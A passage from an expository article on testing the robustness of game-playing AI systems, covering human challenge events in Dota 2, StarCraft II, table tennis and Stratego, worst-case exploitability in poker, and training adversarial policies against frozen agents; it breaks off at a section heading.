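*Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (Rubin, September 2026) directly compares the two kinds of performance in Legends of Code and Magic, a card game designed for AI competitions in which players cannot see each other's hands. The reigning champion, ByteRL, chooses its moves with a neural network and does not look ahead. Rubin built an agent that looks ahead by guessing many possible versions of the hidden cards and searching for a good turn across them.

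This agent won 50.5 per cent of its games against ByteRL without any special knowledge of ByteRL's deck. Rubin then trained a separate attacker against each agent, keeping the defending agent fixed. Each attacker approximated the best response, the strategy that scores highest against a given opponent. The attackers won 90.1 per cent of games against ByteRL but only 61.9 per cent against the searching agent, a 28-point gap that the nearly even match between the two agents had not revealed.

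The searching agent split its games evenly with ByteRL, but the two were probably not level under the conditions of the attack. The agent knew its opponent's deck when it faced the attacker, but not in the even games, and it considered fewer possible versions of the hidden cards under attack. With the deck known, it won 59.6 per cent of its games against ByteRL. Rubin also trained only one attacker against each defence, and another training run might have found a better way to beat the searching agent. Even so, when the agent was set to consider more possibilities, its attacker won 69.3 per cent, still 21 points less than the attacker against ByteRL. Sampling error is about three points either way in 1,000 games, too small to explain that gap.

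Rubin also ran a much longer match between ByteRL and a version of the agent that used more search and did not know the deck. Rubin fixed the number of games in advance at 10,000, and the agent won 51.35 per cent of them, with an interval of 50.37 to 52.33. It took that many games to establish a win rate little more than one point above 50 per cent, and the result did not reveal that a trained opponent could beat ByteRL nine times out of ten. Rubin did not train an attacker against the version that won the long match, so its worst case remains unknown.

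## Ask what happens when opponents can try again

The attackers that Rubin trained could practise for as long as they needed against an opponent that never changed, whereas the human challengers in most famous matches played only a few games. A few systems have faced the same people several times, or a large public, and those contests are better evidence of robustness.

In a first game against an unfamiliar program, most people play as well as they can. After losing, they can ask why and try something different, including moves that would be foolish against a person. If they share what worked, other players can start from there. A system that isn't updated between games will keep making the same mistake whenever an opponent sets it up.

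Suppose that each game gives challengers a 1 per cent chance of discovering a strategy that reliably beats the system. The chance of discovering it at least once in n games is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

This is 2 per cent for a two-game match, about 40 per cent for 50 games and more than 99.99 per cent for 1,000. The formula assumes that earlier games don't affect the chance of success in the next one. Real players do better than this if they learn from failed attempts, and worse if they keep repeating the same ideas. If players share their findings, n is the total number of games they all play.

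### Dota 2: from one opponent to five

In Dota 2, two teams of five each try to destroy the Ancient, a building in the other team's base. Each player controls one character, called a hero. Weak computer-controlled soldiers called creeps march along three lanes towards the enemy base. Some tournaments also include one-on-one games, and OpenAI started with those.

In August 2017, OpenAI's one-on-one Dota 2 bot beat a series of leading professionals within a week. *More on Dota 2* (2017) lists a 10–0 win over Arteezy, a 6–0 win over Sumail and a 2–0 win over Dendi, a former world champion. Sumail called the bot unbeatable, although he won two games out of three against the previous day's version.

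Another professional, Pajkatt, had won a game against the bot that Monday by buying an unusual item early, a magic wand that restores health. He lured the bot into a fight and then healed himself. The bot was normally very good at predicting who would win a fight, but it had never faced an opponent who bought the wand early. OpenAI added the purchase to the bot's training games, so by the time other professionals played it later that week, the bot had trained against Pajkatt's trick.

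OpenAI then set up the bot at The International, Dota 2's world championship, and let attendees try to beat it by any means. The prize for winning was a free in-game item, according to Upcomer's *OpenAI Five defeat Dota 2 champions OG in showmatch*. In more than 1,000 games, players found three kinds of exploit:

- They made the bot's creeps chase them as soon as the creeps appeared. Eventually dozens of creeps were following the player around the map, and the bot's defensive tower wore down and fell.
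- They bought two items that made their hero much faster than the bot's, killed it early and used the head start to kill it again.
- They killed it at the very start by landing three to five hits with a difficult spell in quick succession.

The spell is the least informative of these, since it required a lot of skill and would presumably work on people too. Leading creeps around the map is better evidence of a weakness peculiar to the AI, because a competent person would notice and respond. A professional with a reputation to protect would be unlikely to try it on stage.

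The five-on-five system, OpenAI Five, faced a different kind of attack on 5 August 2018. It won its first two games, each in less than 25 minutes, against a team of very strong players, four of whom had played professionally. For the third game, the audience picked the program's heroes and deliberately gave it a bad combination. The program estimated its chance of winning at 95 per cent at the start of the first game but at only 2.9 per cent for the third (OpenAI, 2018), which it lost after 36 minutes.

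The audience had deliberately put the program at a disadvantage before play began. A good human team with the same heroes might well have lost too, so the defeat is weak evidence of a flaw in how the program played. But the defeat matters for any system that an adversary can put into a bad situation, because anyone who tests such a system only from favourable starting points will overestimate it.

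Later that month, OpenAI Five lost to the Brazilian team paiN Gaming and then to a team of Chinese stars at The International. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) explains that these opponents were much better than the earlier ones and that a third party had chosen the heroes. The rules for couriers, the units that deliver items, had also changed. Each hero used to have its own invulnerable courier, which let the program attack almost constantly. Now each team shared one courier that could die, and OpenAI Five had trained with it for only six days. OpenAI doubted that this change caused the losses and thought the program needed more training and fewer scripted parts.

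With so many changes at once, two defeats are not enough to show what caused them. However, PC Gamer's *Open AI bots fall to human Dota 2 players at The International 2018* reports that both teams spent part of their games trapping the bots in situations the bots could not escape. Good players had begun experimenting during their first game.

### The win over OG and the request for 50 games

The version of OpenAI Five that beat OG in April 2019 had used eight times as much training computation as the version that lost in 2018. It won 99.9 per cent of its games against the 2018 version, according to OpenAI (2019). The match against OG used 17 of the game's 117 heroes and left out items that let a player control several units at once. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* adds that hand-written scripts still made some decisions, including the order in which heroes bought items.

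After the match, a commentator asked OG's N0tail whether his team could win at least one game out of five. N0tail, as quoted by the blogger Irpan, said they would certainly win one, would win more often if they played ten, and would win "very very reliably" if they could play 50. He thought the program had exploitable flaws in how it dealt with vision (which parts of the map each team can see). Losing players often say such things, and OG never got a 50-game rematch to prove it. But his claim is compatible with the score, because a team that needs ten games to work out an opponent will usually lose a two-game match.

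Irpan expected someone to find a trick strategy once the public could play OpenAI Five, because far more people would try to beat it than had faced AlphaGo's successor in its 60 online games.

### Four days in the Arena

The Arena ran for 78 hours, from the evening of Thursday 18 April 2019 until just before midnight on Sunday. OpenAI announced it as a test of how far the program is "exploitable or can otherwise be reliably beaten", which is a better question than most public matches are designed to answer. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* notes that OpenAI had switched off the program's learning. Every team therefore faced the same version and could repeat whatever worked.

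Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand, was the first to beat the AI, winning a 45-minute game after 459 games and just over six hours of play. Three teams had won by the 1,000th game and 29 by the end. According to GamesBeat, four teams won twice in a row and three won three times in a row.

ONE Esports describes how another team won its ten games in a row. The players split up to attack along different lanes and avoided group fights. They killed the program's creeps before the creeps could reach the players' base. This weakened the program's attacks, because buildings in Dota 2 are much harder to damage when the attackers have no creeps nearby. The players also used invisibility, which the program handled badly, to escape ambushes or to attack a building and get away. Once the program's Ancient was exposed, they destroyed it quickly with items designed for damaging buildings, because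 the program was slow to defend it.

This strategy avoided large group battles, which were OpenAI Five's strength. OpenAI's paper says that the program relied heavily on them and that early versions struggled to recover when an opponent avoided fights. The final version had learned to gather resources when it was behind, but this evidently did not help enough against a team that kept its heroes apart.

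Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, concluded that nobody had found "the kinds of easy-to-execute exploits" that affect hand-programmed bots. The evidence mostly supports him. Players discussed the program's weaknesses on Reddit and Discord throughout the event, so an easy trick would have spread and the number of winning teams would have climbed steeply. Instead, about three new winning teams appeared in the first 1,000 games and about four per 1,000 games after that. The winners were also strong players, with an average rating of 6,500 on a scale where OpenAI had put 58 per cent of players below 3,000 two years earlier.

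But the run of ten wins suggests that a strategy can be hard to execute and still be reliable. Other teams had little time to learn it in the 78 hours the Arena was open. A normal game takes about 45 minutes, so a team that played five hours a day could finish perhaps 20 games in that time. The average team played far fewer, and a team that discovered something promising on Sunday evening could not come back on Monday to improve it.

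The players also had no copy of the program, so they couldn't replay a promising position, run games faster than normal speed or train a program of their own against it. People playing at normal speed can try very little of what a program could. If each of the 7,257 games had lasted 45 minutes, the public would have played for about seven and a half months in total. OpenAI Five had trained on about 45,000 years of play against itself.

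Brockman went further and said that the result gave OpenAI more confidence that it could make future systems "robust and hard to subvert". The evidence doesn't support that, since KataGo's weakness apparently went unnoticed through years of public use. The Arena showed that OpenAI Five had no weakness that players could easily find and use over one long weekend, and that at least one skilled team could beat it repeatedly.

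### AlphaStar: many games, but few second attempts

AlphaStar's 10–0 record against two StarCraft II professionals seems to be weaker evidence that it could withstand repeated attempts than it first appears. In December 2018 it beat Dario "TLO" Wünsch 5–0 and then Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz 5–0. DeepMind kept the results secret until 24 January 2019. All ten games used the same map, and both sides played Protoss, one of the game's three races, though TLO normally played a different one.

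However, *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* points out that the professionals faced a different agent in every game (Korzekwa, 2019). DeepMind had chosen several agents with different styles from the population it trained. If MaNa noticed a weakness in one agent, the next might not have it. The agents may have shared some weaknesses because their training was similar, but his 5–0 loss was closer to five first games against different opponents than to five games against the same one.

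The agents saw the whole visible map at once and gave commands without a mouse or keyboard. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) reports that the agents averaged about 280 actions per minute, fewer than MaNa's 390, and took an average of 350 milliseconds to react. DeepMind concluded that they had won through better decisions rather than speed or their view of the map.

Korzekwa disagrees, and his measurements are more convincing than the averages. Many of a professional's actions are repeated key presses that accomplish little. AlphaStar was fastest in combat, where each command mattered. In each of its wins over MaNa, it fought at nearly 500 actions per minute or more for at least five seconds. Human professionals mostly peaked at 200 to 350 in combat. Korzekwa thinks this speed probably decided the matches, though he admits that useful actions are hard to separate from wasted ones.

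MaNa got another chance during the live broadcast in January, this time against an agent that had to move a camera around the map, as a person does. It had trained for only seven days, half as long as the agents that beat him, though DeepMind's internal ratings still put it well above both professionals. MaNa won. *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019), a report on the StarCraft site TL.net, credits his careful scouting and a powerful army of units called Immortals, which overwhelmed AlphaStar's massed Stalkers. MaNa also harassed the agent with raids, and it repeatedly mismanaged its units in response.

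Korzekwa considers three explanations for the loss. The agent may have found the camera too hard to manage, it may have needed more training, or all the agents may have had obvious flaws that MaNa had finally learned to exploit. He favours the first two. Agents with as little training as this one had lost 94 per cent of their games against those that beat MaNa in December. But he doesn't dismiss the third, because nobody outside DeepMind knew whether the stronger agents had ever learned to handle such raids. Letting MaNa try the same raids on the December agents would have helped to decide between these explanations.

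### What anonymous games can and cannot measure

In July 2019 DeepMind entered experimental versions of AlphaStar in StarCraft II's European ladder, the online system that matches players of similar skill. Players could opt in, but they did not know which of their opponents was the AI. These versions used the in-game camera view, and after consulting professional players, DeepMind had limited their speed.

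Because AlphaStar played anonymously, people played it as they would anyone else, without nerves about facing a famous machine or tricks aimed at one. Korzekwa examined games that players believed they had played against it. The suspected accounts won 90 to 95 per cent of their early games and reached Grandmaster rank, which is reserved for the top 200 players in a region. He estimates that they also won most of their games against other Grandmasters, but would not have been favourites in a rematch with TLO.

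The same secrecy removed most of the chances to exploit the system. Players who lost did not know they had lost to a program, could not demand a rematch and had no reason to take notes on its habits. The Dutch player Lowko became suspicious near the end of a game that he went on to win, but he learned only from the replay that his opponent had never used control groups, the keyboard shortcuts strong players use to select their units.

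In other replays, the suspected agents trapped themselves inside their own bases with badly placed buildings and kept using tactics that were not working. An opponent who knew about these habits could have tried to trigger them. The ladder results therefore give a fairly good estimate of AlphaStar's average-case performance but little evidence about its worst case. DeepMind could have measured both by following the anonymous games with a period in which the accounts were labelled and anyone could challenge them again.

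### Table tennis: a weakness that players felt

Opponents of a table tennis robot get quick feedback because they can try a new kind of shot every few seconds. In *Achieving Human Level Competitive Robot Table Tennis*, D'Ambrosio, Abeyruwan and colleagues (2024) tested a Google DeepMind robot against 29 people who had never played it. A professional coach had sorted them into four skill levels. Everyone played three games, even if one side won the first two.

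| Opponents | Matches the robot won | Points the robot won |
|---|---|---|
| Beginners | 100% | 72% |
| Intermediate players | 55% | 50% |
| Two advanced levels | 0% | 34% |

The robot won its first game against every beginner and intermediate player. It did worse in the second game and recovered somewhat in the third. The researchers suggest that people were nervous at first and then found its weaknesses, while the robot was also adapting to them. It had 17 trained skills, such as a fast forehand. After each shot, it adjusted its preference for the skill it had just used, based on whether the ball landed on the table. The researchers' explanation is plausible, but with 29 players spread over four levels, some of the change between games could be chance.

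Players found that the robot had trouble with underspin, backward rotation that tends to keep the ball low after it bounces. It returned only about half of balls with some underspin and almost none of those with a lot. A safety rule stopped the paddle from getting close to the table, and the robot was bad at reading extreme spin. Adapting could not solve this because the robot could only choose among 17 skills, none of which let it reach the ball.

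People who mentioned underspin after their second or third game were significantly more likely to have won their match. They were also better players, so the study does not show how much noticing the weakness helped. Some intermediate players noticed it but could not hit the shots needed to exploit it.

The rules also protected the robot. The human always served because the robot couldn't, and neither player could win or lose a point on the serve itself. That removed one of the human's best opportunities to use heavy underspin. When D'Ambrosio and colleagues let five people score on their serves, the robot won only one match, against a beginner. It missed many underspin serves, and earlier tests had found that its spin detector recognised only 40 per cent of such serves.

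### Ace against the same player twice

Sony AI's Ace played under much more demanding rules. In April 2025 it faced five elite players, each with more than ten years of experience, and two professionals from Japan's T.League. The players could use their own rackets and serve normally, and licensed umpires judged every point. The one change from international rules was that the first side to reach 11 points won the game, without needing a two-point lead. *Outplaying elite table tennis players with an autonomous robot* (Dürr, El Gheche and colleagues, 2026) reports that Ace won three of its five matches against the elite players and seven of the 13 games. It lost both matches against the professionals, winning one of the seven games.

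None of the players had faced Ace before, and Sony AI had not prepared it with data about them. These first meetings did not test what would happen once an opponent had studied Ace. A match of two to five games gives a player some time to adapt, but much less than professionals normally have to study a rival.

Ace's matches in 2026 come closer to such a test, because each professional played it at least twice on the same day. By then, Sony AI had retrained it with a larger network, given it stronger motors and made its ball detection faster. Ace won six of the eight first matches and nine of the 14 later ones. With so few matches, a fall from 75 to 64 per cent is far too small to show that professionals in general were learning to beat it.

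Individual players' results did change from match to match. Ryuzaki, once ranked 99th among men, lost his first match 11–3, 11–2 and then won the next two. Kihara lost all three of her matches but won her only game in the last. Igarashi won first and then lost. Shiomi won one match out of four in February, then lost both matches she played three weeks later. She may have faced a better robot the second time, since Sony AI used its matches against professionals to keep improving Ace.

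Ono won all three of his matches against Ace, which scored fewer points each time. Yet Ono's best world ranking, 296th, was the lowest of the four men who played. Okano, whose best was 179th, lost both of his matches two weeks later. Ono's style may have worked well against Ace, or Ace may have improved before it played Okano. Sony AI should invite Ono back most often, because an opponent who keeps winning can reveal more about a system's weaknesses than one who loses.

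Hirano said after losing that people's emotions make their weaknesses easy to spot, and that she could not play mind games with a robot. This gives Ace an advantage in a first meeting, but the advantage might fade as players learn its habits, such as the nine combinations of aim and spin from which it samples its shots. Sony AI has trained Ace to vary these, but a player with weeks of practice against it could look for patterns that are too hard to see in an afternoon.

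### Comparing attempts, access and incentive

| Contest | Attempts | Access to the system | Reason to look for weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-on-one Dota 2 bot, public event | Over 1,000 games | Play on site | A free in-game item |
| OpenAI Five v OG | 2 games | One live match | Prestige |
| OpenAI Five Arena | 7,257 games | Play online for 78 hours | Prestige and a public leaderboard |
| AlphaStar v TLO and MaNa | 11 games, each against a different agent | One game per agent | Prestige |
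| AlphaStar on the ladder | Many games | Play without knowing it | Ladder rank only |
| Google DeepMind's table tennis robot | 3 games per person | Play in person | Volunteers' curiosity |
| Ace in 2026 | 2 to 4 matches per player per day | Play in person | Volunteers' professional pride |

The public found several ways to beat the one-on-one Dota 2 bot but only one well-documented, repeatable way to beat OpenAI Five, even though OpenAI Five faced seven times as many attempts. OpenAI Five was trained with about 100 times as much computation, and its opponents had to coordinate five people to try out an idea. The difference is some evidence that training made easy exploits rarer.

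Incentives were modest throughout. A free item or some publicity can persuade people to spend an evening trying strange tactics, but probably not months developing one. A criminal or a hostile army might have far more to gain from making a deployed system fail. A large prize could narrow that gap if the organisers paid for repeatable failures rather than just a single win.

In every case, challengers had to play complete games at normal speed, and the owner could watch and end the event at any time. Someone attacking a closely supervised service faces similar limits, so the Arena is reasonable evidence about that kind of attacker, but poor evidence about someone who steals or downloads a copy of the system.

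## Measure the worst case: exploitability

A public challenge like the Arena reveals only the weaknesses that somebody finds in the time available. Game theory has a more direct measure, exploitability, which is based on how much the best possible opponent would win. A computer can calculate it exactly for small games. Poker researchers have used it for years alongside ordinary matches, and the two often rank programs differently.

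### Best responses and equilibrium

A two-player game is zero-sum if one player's gain is always the other's loss. A strategy is a complete plan for playing the game. It can include randomness, such as bluffing with a certain hand one time in five.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other, so neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. In a finite two-player zero-sum game, every equilibrium gives the first player the same average result, known as the value of the game. An equilibrium strategy earns at least this value on average against any opponent. This guarantee does not hold in games with three or more players.

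Any other strategy may fall short of the value when it meets its best response. The shortfall is

δ(s) = v − u(s, b(s))

Here s is the strategy under test and b(s) is the best response to it. The player using s gets an average result of u(s, b(s)) against that best response, and v is the value of the game for that player.

Many games treat the two players differently, for instance by letting one move first. In *Approximate Exploitability* (2020), Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues therefore define exploitability as the average shortfall over the two seats:

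exploitability = ½ × [(v₁ − u₁) + (v₂ − u₂)] = −½ × (u₁ + u₂)

The subscripts mark the seat, and each u is the strategy's result in that seat against its best response. The game is zero-sum, so v₂ = −v₁ and the values cancel. A tester therefore needs only the best response's average winnings and doesn't have to find the game's value, which is generally as hard as finding perfect play.

### A winning record with a hole in it

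Suppose a program plays rock 40 per cent of the time, paper 30 per cent and scissors 30 per cent. It scores 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. It meets a crowd that plays rock 20 per cent of the time, paper 20 per cent and scissors 60 per cent. Its average result is its chance of winning minus its chance of losing:

(0.4 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.2) − (0.4 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2) = 0.36 − 0.32 = 0.04

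After 1,000 games the program would be about 40 points ahead. But against an opponent who always plays paper, it wins the 30 per cent of games in which it plays scissors and loses the 40 per cent in which it plays rock, averaging −0.10 points per game. Always playing rock against it would break even, and always playing scissors would lose, so paper is the best response. The value of rock-paper-scissors is zero, so the program's exploitability is 0.10.

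Always playing paper beats this program, even though it is a terrible strategy in general. Anyone who notices it can win every game by playing scissors.

Two other strategies make the contrast sharper:

| Strategy | Average against the crowd | Average against its best response |
|---|---|---|
| Always rock | +0.40 | −1.00 |
| Rock 40%, paper 30%, scissors 30% | +0.04 | −0.10 |
| One third each | 0 | 0 |

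In rock-paper-scissors, ranking strategies by their results against the crowd gives the reverse of ranking them by their worst case. Always playing rock takes full advantage of a crowd that overuses scissors, but it loses every game to an opponent who switches to paper. An equal mix of the three moves is the equilibrium strategy, so nobody can beat it on average, but it also gains nothing from the crowd's mistakes.

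For the same reason, a nearly perfect opponent can be a poor test of robustness. Timbers and colleagues had a near-equilibrium program play Leduc poker, a tiny six-card version of poker, against a program trained by a standard reinforcement learning method. The near-equilibrium program won 0.72 chips a hand. A best response to the trained program would have won about 2.39, so the match revealed only 30 per cent of the weakness. Measuring the rest requires an opponent that adapts to the program it faces.

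### Poker, where both measures exist

Researchers have mostly studied two-player Texas hold'em. Each player gets two private cards, and up to five shared cards appear over four rounds of betting. Before the deal, one player must put in a fixed bet called the big blind, and the other must put in half as much. Researchers usually report results in thousandths of a big blind (mbb) per hand. A player who immediately folds every hand alternates between losing 1,000 mbb and 500 mbb, an average loss of 750 mbb per hand.

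Limit hold'em fixes the size of each bet and has about 10¹⁴ decision points, barely few enough to calculate the best response exactly. The program Polaris beat professionals at it in 2008, but researchers didn't publish a practical way to do the calculation until 2011. They could then check whether a change to a program had improved its worst case, without waiting for an opponent to find a flaw. By 2015 the program Cepheus had an exploitability of about 1 mbb, so small that a lifetime of hands would probably not reveal it. Its strategy fills 11 terabytes and took more than 900 years of processor time to compute.

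For practical purposes, this settles the question of robustness in two-player limit hold'em. Even an opponent who knew Cepheus's entire strategy and practised against it for years would gain almost nothing, a claim too strong for any match result to support.

No-limit hold'em, the game Libratus played, is far bigger because players choose the size of their bets. In January 2017, Libratus beat four professionals by 147 mbb a hand over 20 days and 120,000 hands, a large sample. The professionals lost at about a fifth of the rate of someone who always folds, which is a heavy defeat at this level. They played for shares of a $200,000 prize, compared notes each evening and looked for weaknesses together.

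However, Libratus changed overnight too. Its precomputed strategy covered only some bet sizes, and the professionals tested it with others. Each night a supercomputer worked out better responses to some of the sizes they had used most, so a weakness they found one day might be gone the next. The result is good evidence about a system whose owners watch for attacks and repair it daily, but weaker evidence about an unchanging copy of the program. The same limit applies to Deep Blue's score, because IBM's team could adjust the program between games.

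### Level in the tournament, terrible in the worst case

Shortly before that match, *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) tested several leading no-limit programs against an opponent designed to exploit them. These programs had solved a simplified game in which similar hands count as the same and only a few bet sizes are allowed. During play, they matched each real situation to the nearest one in the simplified game.

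The opponent uses a method called local best response, which can look up how often the program would take each action with every possible hand. It starts by treating all the program's possible hands as equally likely, then updates these probabilities after each action. If the program makes a certain bet with half of its strong hands but only a tenth of its weak ones, seeing that bet makes each strong hand five times as likely relative to each weak one. The opponent then estimates what it would win from folding, calling or raising, on the simplifying assumption that the program either folds at once or the hand continues with no more betting, and takes the action with the highest estimate.

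This is a crude way to play. But the opponent does play legal poker, so it can never win more on average than a true best response would. Whatever it wins is therefore a lower bound on the program's worst-case loss. The table gives the bounds in mbb:

| Program | Opponent may only fold or call | Opponent's best result with raises allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 1,048 | 5,062 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 721 | 4,789 |
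| Slumbot 2016 | 522 | 4,020 |
| Act1 2016 | 407 | 3,302 |

Even allowing for sampling error, each program loses more than 3,180 mbb a hand to an opponent that knows its strategy, over four times what it would lose by folding every hand. Yet Slumbot and Act1 had come second and third in the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition, where the winning margin in every match among the top three was less than 24 mbb a hand. The tournament results did not reveal this weakness, which is more than a hundred times larger than those margins.

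The ranking of the programs also changed. Slumbot beat Act1 when they met, but the local best response won less from Act1. That does not prove that Act1 is more robust, since a better opponent might win more from Act1 than from Slumbot.

Most of the losses came from treating similar hands as identical, and unusual bets added less. The opponent could win thousands of mbb from Slumbot using only one ordinary raise size and all-in bets, both of which the program's simplified game almost certainly included.

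The figures apply to an attacker who can query a copy of the program without limit. A professional would not win three big blinds a hand from these programs, because no professional knows how they would play every hand. The programs also date from 2016. Libratus recalculated its strategy for the later betting rounds during play, so it may not have had the same weakness.

### Why a failed search proves little

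A lower bound on exploitability is informative only when it is high. Lisý and Bowling show this with a fifth program, which distinguishes between all possible hands but considers only a few bet sizes. With betting limited to those sizes, the game is small enough to calculate exactly how much a true best response wins, which is 90 mbb a hand. The local best response lost 536 using the same sizes, so a tester who relied on that result might have called the program unexploitable. When the local best response could choose from 56 bet sizes, it won 2,403.

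Small decisions about how to search also changed the result. When the opponent could raise from the first round, it won only 619 mbb a hand from Hyperborean 2013. It won 5,062 when it waited until the third round to raise, because by then it had learned more about the program's cards and had not scared the program into folding. The first test alone would have underestimated the program's weakness by a factor of eight.

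For most famous games, testers can only run a search like this, because finding an exact best response requires working through every situation the fixed program could face. No-limit hold'em has around 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, and Go is even larger. Exact calculation is also infeasible in StarCraft, where the map is partly hidden and players can give several commands a second.

In chess and Go, an exact figure for exploitability would not be much use anyway. Against a program that always makes the same move in the same position, one winning line of play is enough to win every game. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program with one such flaw is exactly as exploitable as a program that always resigns. They differ in how hard the flaw is to find, so the amount of training an attacker needs is often more informative than its final win rate.

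### Training an approximate best response

Timbers and colleagues replaced the hand-written poker opponent with one that learns. If one player's strategy is fixed, that player is effectively part of the environment, like the deck of cards. Finding the best response is then an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. Their attacker combines a neural network with tree search. In games with hidden cards, it uses the target's own strategy to infer which hands the target is likely to hold.

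They first checked the attacker in games small enough for an exact answer. Against opponents with known weaknesses, it found 86 to 97 per cent of the possible winnings in Leduc poker and Liar's dice when it used a neural network. In a simplified form of Texas hold'em, they compared it with the local best response:

| Target | Share found by the trained attacker | Share found by local best response |
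|---|---|---|
| Always calls | 69% | 99% |
| Plays at random | 99% | 65% |

Each method missed about a third of a weakness that the other found almost completely. The local best response assumes its opponent will keep calling, so it does well when that is true. Running several different attacks is therefore better than relying on one, even against very simple opponents.

The researchers then attacked chess and Go programs they had trained with the method of AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo. In chess, the attacker learned to beat a version saved after 50,000 training steps, but not versions saved after 100,000 or more. Opponents that would do well against these later versions almost certainly existed, since the versions could not beat the chess engine Stockfish above its fifth difficulty level. The attacker's failure therefore does not show that they were robust. Timbers and colleagues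 think the attacker, which began with random weights, never won a game and so had no successes to learn from.

The attack on the Go program succeeded however much the program searched, although more search made the exploit take longer to find. The program was fairly strong and won every game against two older Go programs without searching. It kept predicting a win until both players passed, then lost on the automatic count because the attacker had left stones on the board that human players would have agreed were dead and removed. Under human scoring the program would have won, so how much this matters depends on the rules where it is used. But it still made a mistake, because its network predicted an almost certain win and gave passing so low a probability that the search hardly examined what would follow.

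Exact calculation is clearly better than training an attacker wherever it is possible, because training takes far more computation. In Leduc poker, an exact best response takes 30 millionths of a second to compute, while the trained attacker needed 150 seconds. For chess and Go, each attack used 68 of Google's specialised AI chips for a day.

### Newer programs and the same gap

Training methods have improved since then, but a higher rating still does not guarantee a better worst case. Ding's Princeton thesis, *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), compares six agents that play the fighting game Street Fighter II. Five were trained with different two-player methods, and the sixth only against the game's built-in opponents. Ding then froze each agent and trained an attacker against it. The attackers won between 88 and 100 per cent of the time. With the same character on both sides, perfect play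 should hold any opponent to about 50 per cent.

One of the five methods was league training, which DeepMind had used for AlphaStar. It includes agents trained to exploit the main one. On the left side of the screen, the best league agent had an Elo rating of 1682, against 1082 for an agent from the simplest two-player method. With a 600-point gap, the higher-rated player should win 97 per cent of games. But the attacker beat the league agent 94 per cent of the time and the other agent 96 per cent, a difference well within the variation between training runs. League training had used about 14 times as many training steps as the simpler method.

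People could beat the agents too. Defending and then throwing low kicks at the right moment worked fairly consistently. This suggests that the trained attackers used at least some tricks that don't need a machine's reactions.

*Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result. The researchers used a language model to write and repeatedly improve search algorithms that can play many different games. They selected algorithms by their results against other programs, without considering exploitability. They then calculated exact best responses in three small games, including Leduc poker and Liar's dice. The new search methods were less exploitable than a standard one, and needed only a tenth to a twentieth as much search to match it. Selecting for better average play can therefore also improve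 the worst case.

The language model had also written code that guesses an opponent's hidden cards or dice from the opponent's actions, but switching this on raised exploitability from 0.91 to 1.21 in Leduc poker and from 0.47 to 0.57 in Liar's dice. Li and colleagues explain that an opponent can cause wrong guesses by acting deceptively. The local best response made similar guesses safely because it knew its target's real strategy, whereas a program that only assumes how its opponent behaves can be exploited through that assumption.

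### Stratego: a person as the attacker

Stratego is a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, in one of more than 10³³ possible ways, and tries to capture the other's flag. DeepMind trained its program DeepNash with a method designed to approach a Nash equilibrium, and in April 2022 it won 42 of 50 games on a public website. But Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) explain in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* why this was a weak test. Most top players had left the site. As on AlphaStar's ladder, those who did play didn't know they were facing a program, so they had no reason to look for weaknesses they could exploit in later games.

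At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost nine, including games against most of the highest-ranked players who faced it. DeepNash's training aims for an equilibrium, but only a separate test can show how close the program has come. Sokota and colleagues asked DeepMind for a match against their own program, Ataraxos, but DeepMind replied that DeepNash's code no longer worked.

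The researchers designed a much better test for Ataraxos. Pim Niemeijer, who has won four world championships, played it 20 times over three weeks. They told him that it would not adapt to him, and gave him time to prepare between games. He received $1,000 for taking part, plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. Ataraxos won 15 games, drew four and lost one. Visitors to the 2025 world championship then played it 40 times and won twice.

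Niemeijer had even more practice in Barrage, a faster version with eight pieces a side. He played 50 games against a version of the program that did not search, losing 26, winning 21 and drawing three. He then played 50 against a version that searched but arranged its pieces in the same way, losing 31, winning 14 and drawing five. Whatever he had learned about the setups did not offset the stronger play.

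Few human contests provide better evidence about the worst case than Niemeijer's, because a leading expert had a reason to look for flaws and repeated attempts against a program that did not change. But Niemeijer could not query the program's network or play thousands of practice games against it. The poker programs from 2016 also looked strong until an opponent with that kind of access played them.

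The attacker that Timbers and colleagues built would not work on Stratego without changes, because it has to list every hidden arrangement the target might have. That is easy for the 1,326 possible hands in hold'em but impossible for Stratego's 10³³ setups. Ataraxos avoids the problem by using a neural network to sample likely arrangements, and an attacker could do the same. Sokota and colleagues have published their code, and training the program cost less than $8,000, so a university group could afford to try.

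## Train an opponent to find weaknesses

Training an attacker can take little compute. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained each attacker against simulated robots in about eight hours on four processor cores. Some attackers won without standing up. Later work, including the attack on KataGo, built on their method.

### The procedure

1. Freeze the victim, the system under test, so that its policy stays the same throughout the attack.
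2. State what the attacker can access. With white-box access, it can read the victim's weights and internal calculations. With gray-box access, as in the attack on KataGo, it can only run the victim's network. With black-box access, it sees only the victim's actions.
3. Set a budget in games, simulated time or computing, and compare it with what the victim's own training used.
4. Reward the attacker for beating this victim and for nothing else.
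5. Train several attackers by reinforcement learning, each from different random weights, and keep the best.
6. Check that the best attacker wins by exploiting a flaw and not by playing better in general.

Researchers call the result an adversarial policy. Freezing the victim simplifies training and is realistic. Gleave and colleagues point out that developers of safety-critical systems usually validate a model and then freeze it so that further training cannot introduce new faults. This also gives an attacker a fixed target.

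The last step needs an ordinary opponent who is weaker than the victim. Wang and colleagues used amateurs, who beat the attacker. An attacker that beats both the victim and the ordinary opponent may simply be the strongest player.

### Robots that lose to an opponent on the ground

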